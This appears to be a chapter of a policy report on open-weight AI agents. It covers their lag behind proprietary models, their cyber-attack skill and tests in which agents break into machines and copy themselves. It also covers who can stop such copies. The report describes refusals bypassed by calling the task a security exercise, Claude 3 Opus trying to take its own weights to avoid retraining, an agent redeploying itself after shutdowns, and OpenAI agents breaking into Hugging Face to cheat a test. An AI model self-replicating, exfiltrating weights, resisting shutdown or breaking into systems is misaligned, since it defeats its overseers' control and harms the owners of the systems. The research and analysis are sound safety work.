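The harness has to preserve this reasoning between tool calls, or the agent must work out the problem again after each one. Earlier reasoning models were built mainly for chat, where software could discard the reasoning once the user had an answer. DeepSeek V3.2 keeps its reasoning through a series of tool calls and drops it when the user sends a new message. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to call tools in the middle of its reasoning. If a harness strips out the reasoning text or returns tool results in the wrong format, these models can perform much worse than their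 published scores.

### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The table lists some of the main open-weight releases since mid-2025. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline that includes most of them. GLM-5's size and test score come from Brain Drip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the model's weights as unrestricted. Most of these models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives both the total and the number used per token where they are known. The hardware listed is a rough minimum for weights stored at about 4 bits each.

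Most of the agent scores are from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model solves by writing a fix that passes the project's tests.

| Model | Release of weights | Parameters, total and active | Licence | Hardware | Agent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion, 32 billion | Modified MIT, with a naming condition for very large products | Eight H100s | 65.8% |
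| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion, 32 billion | MIT | Four H100s | 64.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion, 5 billion | Apache 2.0 | One 80 GB chip | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion, 37 billion | MIT | Eight H100s | 73.1% |
| GLM-5, followed by GLM-5.2 | February and June 2026 | 744 billion, 40 billion (GLM-5) | Unrestricted (GLM-5) | Eight H100s (GLM-5) | 77.8% (GLM-5) |
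| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion in total | Moonshot's own, with conditions for large sellers (K3) | Sixteen H200s | 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |

The last score isn't comparable with the others because it comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer and harder test of command-line work, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. Developers also choose their own harnesses and settings. Moonshot, for example, ran its model at maximum reasoning effort, mostly inside Anthropic's Claude Code (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

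Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training after the initial stage. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement to much more reinforcement learning, carried out jointly across hundreds of fields. The company chose one example of a long task to describe, in which the model built a simulation of a walking human. Over 167 rounds of work, the simulated figure went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds.

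The largest models have become harder to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost three times as many parameters as Kimi K2, so running the best open-weight agent now takes more hardware than it did a year ago.

### How far open-weight models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in days. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached that score.

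On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model, at 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest overall, at 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The 93-day gap includes the 29 days since Moonshot published the weights. It was 64 days at publication and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before publishing the weights. Raschka counts from the publication date, which makes sense here because Moonshot could cut off every user until then.

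Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks. They found an average gap of four months and 8 points between January and late May, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The two methods broadly agree, although an average over several months isn't the same as a gap on one day.

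The best proprietary model has since moved further ahead on that index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The best open-weight model in Epoch AI's spring data, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. Moonshot has since released two much stronger models, so these numbers don't show the present gap.

Both indexes measure only public products. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight developers could be further behind the best existing models than the indexes show.

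Individual benchmarks can make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is. By February 2026, according to Brain Drip, the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the best models all do well on a test, their scores are little help in telling them apart.

Open-weight models also lag further behind closed models on tests that their developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compares 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may be training too closely for the public tests, intentionally or not. The private tests may also cover different skills, so the larger gap doesn't prove that any developer has inflated a score.

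### Reliability over long tasks

An operator who plans to leave an agent alone needs to know how often it will finish a job, as well as how difficult a problem it can sometimes solve. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind leading proprietary models on this measure. At any given time, a leading proprietary model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

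Mozilla gives a limit of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the equivalent open-weight model would have a limit of about 7 hours. Each model would fail half the tasks at its limit. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the 12-hour model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 1 hour 50 minutes, and the 7-hour model on tasks of about an hour. The risk probably isn't constant, but the tasks a model can complete dependably are clearly much shorter than its limit.

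The length of task that open-weight models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for proprietary models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems doubtful because Epoch AI's broader estimate of the gap grew over the preceding period.

Simulated cyberattacks provide some direct evidence of how well open-weight models perform long tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short security problems and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short problems, it did about as well as proprietary models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

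This result is consistent with open-weight models falling further behind as tasks get longer, but AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it had fewer long tests. AISI also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining its plan.

4o4-ai quotes Lambert, who studies open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, as saying that proprietary models tend to be more robust than open-weight models with similar scores. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests that proprietary developers could gain a further advantage by training directly on users' feedback. A company that hosts its own model sees where agents fail in ordinary work, which a developer usually can't see when its model runs on other people's machines. This lack of contact prevents the developer from shutting an agent off and makes it harder to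 improve the next model.

### Models that fit on one machine

Nearly all these comparisons use the largest open-weight models. Sixteen H200s are far beyond the second firm's budget, so its agent will be more than 93 days behind.

Epoch AI gave the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model released in February 2026 a score of about 145, with a likely range of 141 to 151. At 4 bits per weight, a model of this size fits on a 24 GB graphics card. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147 in April 2025, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind the best proprietary models when it came out.

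The difference between large and small open-weight models was nevertheless modest. Kimi K2.5, which has roughly 30 times as many parameters, scored 148 a month earlier. A small model can therefore come close to a much larger one on a general index but may still be less reliable. The second firm could test reliability by running its own mailbox tasks many times and counting the failures.

gpt-oss-120b, which would fit on McCanna's computer, falls between these sizes. It scored 141 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, 9 points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later.

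### Saxe's argument about GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, shortly before or during the weeks when nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5. About a week after its release, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the government was worrying about the wrong model.

Attackers who used a hosted model had to keep opening accounts and find ways around its refusals. Even if they managed both, the provider kept a record from which others could later learn their methods, goals and targets. Saxe compares this to hiding in a panopticon, a prison in which guards can watch every inmate. He thinks the risk of exposure had discouraged many attackers from using AI agents seriously.

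Saxe thought GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it was the first open-weight model that many people considered capable of long agent tasks. Attackers could train away its refusals and run it on eight H200s in a warehouse. He expected a black market to form around such models, with criminals selling access and attack harnesses much as they already sell malware. He concluded that governments should put less effort into keeping the best hosted models from attackers and more into getting them to defenders, even if some attackers also gained access.

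His account of what providers can see fits the cases in Anthropic's reports, where investigators read attackers' plans and unfinished code. But the prospect of discovery may not have deterred attackers. Criminals used stolen keys for weeks, and two groups probably based in China chose ChatGPT even though capable local models were available.

Saxe's claim about GLM-5.2's ability is partly right. The model matched Opus 4.5, his example of the new generation of agents, in AISI's long test. But he also repeated reports that it was as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, or nearly so. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best American proprietary models.

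One reader replied that DeepSeek's V4 models were already very powerful, and wondered why attackers hadn't adopted them as they had Claude Code. The reader suggested that large models are hard to run privately and that inference companies may monitor their customers. Both points apply to GLM-5.2 too. A successful ransomware group can afford eight H200s, but a less experienced criminal might still prefer a stolen API key. The hacker in Unit 42's investigation used DeepSeek's own service, where DeepSeek could see the requests.

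Others disagree about how much open-weight models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different organisations, since Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a large model during an emergency and most hospitals don't.

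The next release strengthened Saxe's concern about ability. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but users hadn't yet received. The model reverse-engineered the fixes to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Lee's results also show that the model is capable.

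GLM-5.3 still trailed the best hosted models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, puts it at the level proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier. These tests show what an attacker could do on private hardware, but not how many attackers have moved there. Model providers would have nothing to report about an attacker who moved successfully.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

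Moonshot tried to limit this kind of use before it published K3.1 Pro. According to Maier, the company noticed during training that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

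It then compared that version with one trained without the removals. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. Each version received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%.

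According to Constantin, the older Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test. The new training would therefore have added about 57 percentage points, and filtering removed 9.5 of those, about a sixth. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but someone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a much better hacking model than K3.

Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in its reinforcement learning, though Moonshot may have meant them for defence. Still, the 81% suggests that most of the model's hacking ability comes from general programming skill, since an agent that can read unfamiliar code, run it and learn from errors has much of what it needs to write an attack. If so, a developer can't remove the hacking ability entirely without making the model worse at ordinary software work.

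According to Maier, Moonshot aimed only to keep its open release from advancing the most dangerous abilities available anywhere. The company says K3.1 Pro is still worse at hacking than proprietary models released at least three months earlier. It also expects open models to help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro too limited already had a slightly better alternative.

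## Tests of whether open-weight agents can copy themselves

An agent that can finish a long job on an unfamiliar computer may also be able to set up a copy of itself there. If the second firm's mailbox agent did this, switching off the office computer would not stop the copy, which might be running on a machine the firm didn't know about.

The first firm's agent could copy its harness, instructions and notes to a new machine, but not Claude's weights. The copy would still have to send requests to Anthropic, so closing the account would stop both the original and the copy. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) therefore chose mainly open-weight models for their tests in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*.

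An agent that runs on downloaded weights may have the weights file on its own machine. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model can't normally read its own weights. However, a harness can run a command that copies the file. (The paper studies a different kind of reproduction, in which tiny models write the code that trains their offspring.) The copy also needs a runtime, a harness, a prompt to start it and a machine with enough memory.

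### Copying to a machine the agent may already use

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave 32 models the same harness and told each agent to copy itself to a second machine. The prompt included that machine's address and passkey. The agent had to transfer its files, work out which software was missing, install it, and start both the model and the harness. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary packages off the agent's list. A trial succeeded if the model and harness both ran on the new machine and answered requests.

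Eleven of the 32 agents copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The best, including one that used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, succeeded seven times. An agent using the 14-billion-parameter version succeeded three times. With only ten trials, a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%. Both "machines" were containers, isolated environments that behave like separate computers, on one physical server.

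The same group's earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported that a Llama model copied itself in five of ten trials and a Qwen model in nine of ten. A critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, accepts that the agents could copy themselves onto another file system but argues that this did not meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. That seems right, because the agents didn't have to find, rent or break into a machine.

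RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark by Black and colleagues, covers more of the process but tests each skill separately. Its tasks fall into four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a protected system, installing them on new machines, and staying in operation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

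The RepliBench score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent with only about a 7% chance of success per attempt has a 50% chance of solving the task. To copy itself, an agent must also complete every stage in turn. If there are four stages and it has an independent 80% chance of passing each, it has only about a 41% chance of passing them all. High scores on RepliBench therefore don't establish that an agent could complete the whole process.

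### The Palisade experiment

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the stages in one test. Their agents had to break into a machine and then install a working copy of themselves on it.

In the main experiment, one container ran the agent and another ran a deliberately vulnerable website, with one planted weakness and no defences. The researchers named the target in the prompt, told the agent to break in and copy itself there, and gave no further help. The agents with open-weight models started a second agent to do the copying, so that neither would fill its context window.

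A run counted as a success if the copied model ran on its new machine and answered requests, even if the copy didn't attack anything itself. Air and colleagues calculated their success rates without the runs in which the model refused the task. The last column below includes those runs.

| Model directing the agent | All runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
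|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The rate without refusals is the better measure of ability. The rate for all runs measures how often the unmodified model carried out the instruction, but it depends heavily on refusals, which varied widely between targets. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of runs against this target, none of 114 runs against a second target, and 78% of 421 runs against a third stage of targets. The researchers could also get around refusals by describing the task as a security exercise. Someone who wanted an agent to spread could do the same or train the refusals away, so the 7% figure is little reassurance.

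Qwen3.6-27B did better than a model more than four times its size, but the samples are too small to show that it is better at copying itself, and the two models used different harnesses. The result does show that a fairly small model can copy itself. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B would fit on a 24 GB graphics card, although Palisade ran it on an 80 GB chip.

Many runs failed after the agent took control of the target. Qwen3.6-27B gained control in 28 runs and transferred its weights in 27, but it got the model running in only 16. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained control in 30 runs, but the second agent started in only half of them. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to the second agent to full context windows and slow transfers, which a better harness might fix.

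Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't reach its own weights, so in its 29 successes it copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. These successes still show that an agent on a hosted model can leave behind an agent that doesn't depend on a provider. Anthropic could have cut off Opus at any step, but it could not have stopped the Qwen model once that model was running on the target.

Older Claude models did much worse. Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse, and Opus 4.5 in 6 of 37. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who considers this improvement between models the new part of the study. All three Claude models took control of the target in nearly every run. The newer models improved almost entirely at transferring the weights and getting the model to work, which are ordinary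 system administration tasks.

In a smaller share of the successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. Nobody had suggested this. A developer could close that route by removing the download page, but the agent could still copy the file it was running on.

### One chain across four machines

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, prepared three of them as targets, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. The agent copied itself to the second machine and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there then copied itself to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

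This demonstration showed that a chain is possible but did not measure how often one succeeds. The researchers had also told each machine where to find the next one. Their container experiments give a better idea of how often a chain would break. Starting each time from a successful copy, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B made another working copy in 10 of 114 runs at the second stage and, excluding refusals, in 6 of 94 runs at the third. With one attempt per stage, it would complete all three stages about once in 930 tries. An agent that could keep trying would succeed much more often.

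### Tests since May

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, gave agents a week to copy themselves across an isolated network of 33 machines, retrying when they failed. They ran 15 separate trials with an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80 GB chip. By the end of a trial, copies were running on an average of 20.4 machines, and some were seven generations removed from the first agent. Individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded only 44% of the time, but later copies could retry where earlier ones had failed.

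Most of these copies did not include the model. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a suitable GPU. Copies on the others ran only the harness and relied on another machine to run the model, much as the first firm's agent relies on Anthropic. To save hardware, the researchers also served the model from a shared pool throughout the main trials. In separate tests on GPU machines, the full installation worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

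In October, two Anthropic researchers looked at much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). They report that a 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also tested whether an agent could spread a model through eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2 completed the whole cycle, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials.

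GLM-5.2 wasn't copying itself either. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, it was installing a separate model with 8 billion parameters, and it reached seven machines in the remaining trial. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), so switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

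Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, is among the critics quoted in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). He objected that the researchers had launched the agents, told them to spread and left the devices without a login, and he called the experiment "engineered to succeed". His criticism of the eight-machine test is fair, and Zhou and Freeman themselves treat its result as an upper bound. The criticism applies less to the hardware test, because many of Palisade's attempts failed at getting a model to run.

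Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. These models would still be slow on cheap devices. The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that rate, a 500-token reply takes about 21 minutes.

### Ability and inclination

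In all the experiments with success rates above, the agent had instructions to copy itself or to spread. The rates therefore measure its ability to do this, not its inclination to try without instructions. After a model upgrade, the mailbox agent might be able to copy itself and still never do anything but answer mail.

Several studies have given agents other work to see whether they are inclined to copy themselves. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the task never mentions replication, but the agent may face heavy demand or a shortage of computing power. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tests more than 20 agents under similar pressures. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, over half of the models attempted to replicate when they had access to Kubernetes, software that starts and stops programs across a group of machines.

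Starting another instance is a normal response to heavy demand, and companies often set Kubernetes to do it automatically. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a more suggestive case, in which an outside process kept shutting down an agent's instances and the agent created a new deployment from the same software image. Even so, the agent may have been trying to keep a service available, and the copy stayed on machines the agent's operator controlled.

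Other evidence comes from artificial situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by December 2025, although the success rate it measured for replication had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

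AISI's finding predates the current models. An agent might also copy itself without any general wish to survive. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because they expected it to help them cheat on a test. An agent could likewise copy itself because a second instance would help it finish a job, or because a shutdown would interrupt the job. None of the studies shows how often agents would do this in ordinary work.

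A malicious operator can prompt a model to copy itself, so for deliberate misuse the model's ability to do so matters much more than its inclination. Developers have nevertheless given this ability less weight in their release rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the thresholds for one level of safeguards in 2026, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases.

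### Surviving outside a laboratory

The targets in these tests were much easier to break into than a well-run company's machines. Palisade's targets had no firewall for web traffic, no intrusion detection and no limits on repeated requests. Every machine in Guan and colleagues' network had at least one planted weakness, and none ran antivirus software or other active defences. An agent on the internet would have to find the weak machines among many secure ones. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would be finding servers that are reachable, poorly protected and equipped with a large enough GPU.

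An agent could rent a machine instead of breaking into one, but it would have to pay. Air and colleagues put the price of the single chip that Qwen3.6-27B used at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. Each additional copy would cost the same. RepliBench includes obtaining resources as a separate skill, but no test of complete copying required an agent to earn money and keep its account open.

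No one has tested whether copies can stay undetected for weeks. Palisade's copies each took 30 to 60 minutes to make, which Air and colleagues contrast with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. But that median covers intrusions in general, and moving 119 GB of weights and keeping a GPU busy would be conspicuous in most offices, though not at a company that trains AI models. The longest trials lasted seven days. Nobody tried to remove the copies, and the researchers didn't try to make them stealthy. Over several weeks, the ordinary failures that can stop the mailbox agent, such as a full disk, could also stop a copy.

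## Who can still stop an agent running on downloaded weights

No model provider can switch off the second firm's mailbox agent, but anyone in the office can unplug the computer. Such an agent can be stopped whenever someone can find the machine and is willing to act. The claim that nobody at all can shut it off becomes more plausible if the machine is hidden, copies run in many places, or the people who control the machines want the copies to keep running.

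Seven kinds of people and organisations can still act against an agent that runs on downloaded weights. Some can end the agent's loop, and others can only take away something it uses.

| Who | What they must know first | What they can do | What they leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's owner | That the agent is on the machine | Stop the programs, wipe the disk or cut the power | Copies on other machines |
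| Cloud company | Which rented machine or customer is involved | Switch off the machine and close the account | Copies with other companies or on private machines |
| Internet provider | The machine's network address | Block its traffic or disconnect the subscriber | The agent, without a connection |
| Domain registrar | A domain name the agent relies on | Suspend the name | The agent, and any connection that doesn't use the name |
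| Payment service | The agent's account or wallet | Freeze the money or refuse payments | The agent, until a bill falls due |
| Platform where the agent has an account | Which account the agent uses | Close the account | The agent and its other accounts |
| Police | A suspect, machine or server, and legal grounds to act | Make arrests, seize machines and get court orders | Machines they haven't found or that are outside their jurisdiction |

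### Finding the machine

A server owner who knows about an agent can stop it in seconds. Delays happen when the owner doesn't know about it or doesn't care. Very few owners of outdated Ollama servers upgraded them, so many would probably ignore a letter about an agent.

A cloud company can match a network address to a customer and switch off the machine without waiting for the owner or knowing that an AI model is running on it. Establishing that the shutdown is justified can take months, even though the shutdown itself takes minutes. Kimwolf, for example, is a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* describes how US authorities tried to seize servers that Kimwolf's operators had rented from the cloud company DigitalOcean. The authorities acted in March 2026, about five months after researchers first noticed the servers.

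A cloud company can disable a machine it hosts or revoke its credentials, but many machines aren't in a cloud. A scan of exposed Ollama servers by SentinelLABS and Censys found that 32% were hosted by the largest cloud companies and another 32% were on home and telecom networks. Security teams usually have no contract with a household and no legal authority over its computer.

The researchers also couldn't identify the kind of network that 16% or 19% of the machines were on, depending on the method. SentinelLABS concludes that nearly a fifth of this infrastructure is anonymous, which is too strong. For these machines, the researchers couldn't tell a home connection from a small hosting company, for example, but some network operator still assigned the address and may know who was using it. An investigator may need a court order or the help of another country's courts to see those records.

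An agent that doesn't accept connections from outside is harder to find, because a scan won't detect it. An investigator would have to start from something the agent did, such as sending an email or logging in to a website, and trace the connection back.

### Cutting the connection

Internet providers can act quickly once they have an address. Lumen, a global network operator, started blocking traffic to and from Kimwolf's command servers in October 2025. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that the botnet's operators restored service within hours. Lumen kept blocking new servers for four months, and its total of more than 550 includes servers used by Aisuru, a related botnet. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers* describes how the operators quickly set up and abandoned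 servers.

A country can disconnect machines much more thoroughly. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) tracked descendants of Mirai, malware that infects cameras, routers and similar devices. Almost all the infected devices in Iran became unreachable at once in late 2022, most likely because the government was restricting the internet during the Mahsa Amini protests. The devices may still have been infected while they were unreachable. An agent with its own model would likewise keep running through a blackout, and could resume its work online when the connection returned.

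Cooperation between providers helps but leaves gaps. Dutch internet providers shared reports of infected machines through a clearing house called AbuseHUB, whose members had over 90% of the country's broadband market. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) found that an average of 39% of the botnet problem was outside its members' networks, especially in those of smaller broadband and hosting companies. The members' share of infected machines fell from around 80% in 2010 to around 60% in 2015, which could mean that members became better at cleaning up, infections moved elsewhere, or both. Someone who wanted to keep an agent running would have good reason to choose one of the smaller companies.

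Domain registrars, which sell names such as example.com, matter less for most agents. A botnet may use a domain name so that infected machines can find their instructions. The mailbox agent doesn't need one because it only makes outgoing connections. If an agent runs a website or a command server under a domain name, the registrar can suspend the name without knowing where the machine is. Since 2024, registrars' contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, have required prompt action against botnets and some other abuse, but set no fixed deadline. Enforcement is uneven enough that Spamhaus (2026), which tracks botnets' command servers, publicly names the companies that struggle to control them.

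Operators can also replace the domain name with a blockchain. According to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*, a new version of Kimwolf gets its orders from the Ethereum blockchain, which no registrar can suspend.

### Money and accounts

A payment service can act against an agent quickly, but only after linking an account or wallet to it. In August 2022, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze coins in wallets linked to the Tornado Cash service on the same day the US government sanctioned those wallets. Identifying the right wallet can take far longer, and cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin have no issuer that can freeze them.

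Freezing money stops a rented machine only when the prepaid time runs out or the next bill arrives. It may never stop an owned machine that uses $13 of electricity a month, because the owner pays for that as part of the office's electricity bill.

Platforms have an advantage over everyone else in the table because they can see what an agent does on their service. They can block it without knowing who runs it or where. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents two days after the break-in began, without knowing where they came from. But when the same company's agents edited a German programming wiki, a small volunteer site that can't watch its accounts as closely as a technology company can, months passed before anyone published evidence of it.

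Closing an agent's account may be enough to stop the harm. If the mailbox agent started sending abusive replies, the email company could suspend the mailbox within minutes of confirming the problem. The agent would still run every half hour, but it could no longer read or answer mail. An agent with accounts on twenty services would be harder to stop, because each service would have to identify it separately.

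### What the police can do

Police can combine these measures and also go after the operator, but they need legal grounds, and merely running an agent on downloaded weights isn't a crime. Even when the crimes are obvious, as with Kimwolf, enforcement can take months. The journalist behind KrebsOnSecurity publicly named a suspect in February 2026, the authorities moved against the servers in March, and Canadian police arrested the suspect in May. By August, researchers had found the rebuilt version.

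Police can sometimes clean machines remotely without waiting for the owners. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI got a court's permission to delete the PlugX malware from thousands of US computers, many of them in homes, and did so. This required a way to make the malware delete itself. Agents built with OpenClaw have no shared deletion command, so police would usually need access to each machine, its operator or the operator's messaging account.

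International cases need more partners. The operation against the Qakbot botnet, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, involved seven countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. An operator in a country that doesn't cooperate may be able to keep operating after losing every machine in other countries.

### Two botnet takedowns

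No one has published measurements of a campaign to remove self-hosted agents from the internet. Botnet takedowns are the closest measured comparison, because they also require defenders to remove software from many machines with different owners.

Emotet was a botnet that had infected more than 1.6 million devices, and its operators rented out access to them. Police seized its servers in January 2021 (Bitsight, *Emotet Botnet Rises Again*). The infected computers took updates from those servers, so the police sent out an update that removed the remaining infections on 25 April.

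Emotet returned on 14 November, less than seven months later. The operators of another botnet, Trickbot, had used Emotet to spread their own software, and now used Trickbot to spread Emotet. Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022) reports about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries by March 2022. That is about 8% of the earlier total, although that total had built up over a much longer period. The takedown therefore had a large effect, but Emotet was back within a year.

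The Sality botnet, active since 2003, was harder to attack because it had no central server. Its infected machines passed orders directly to one another. Each machine kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that others could reach from the internet, and checked every 40 minutes that they were still online. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the security company and its partners used these checks against the botnet on 31 August 2026.

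Computers infected with Sality accepted any computer that answered in the right format as part of their network. The defenders could therefore join the network and replace the real super peers on the infected machines' lists with their own computers. They couldn't directly contact most of the infected machines, which were behind firewalls, so they cleared those machines' lists when the machines contacted them. Police in several countries also acted against the web addresses from which Sality downloaded more malware.

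The operation cut more than 15,000 machines off from the operator but didn't remove the malware already installed on them, which stayed active. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that the operator was still at large and that CrowdStrike called the operation the most complex takeover it had ever carried out. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, a nonprofit and internet providers still had to find the infected machines so that their owners could be warned. It is too early to know whether Sality will return.

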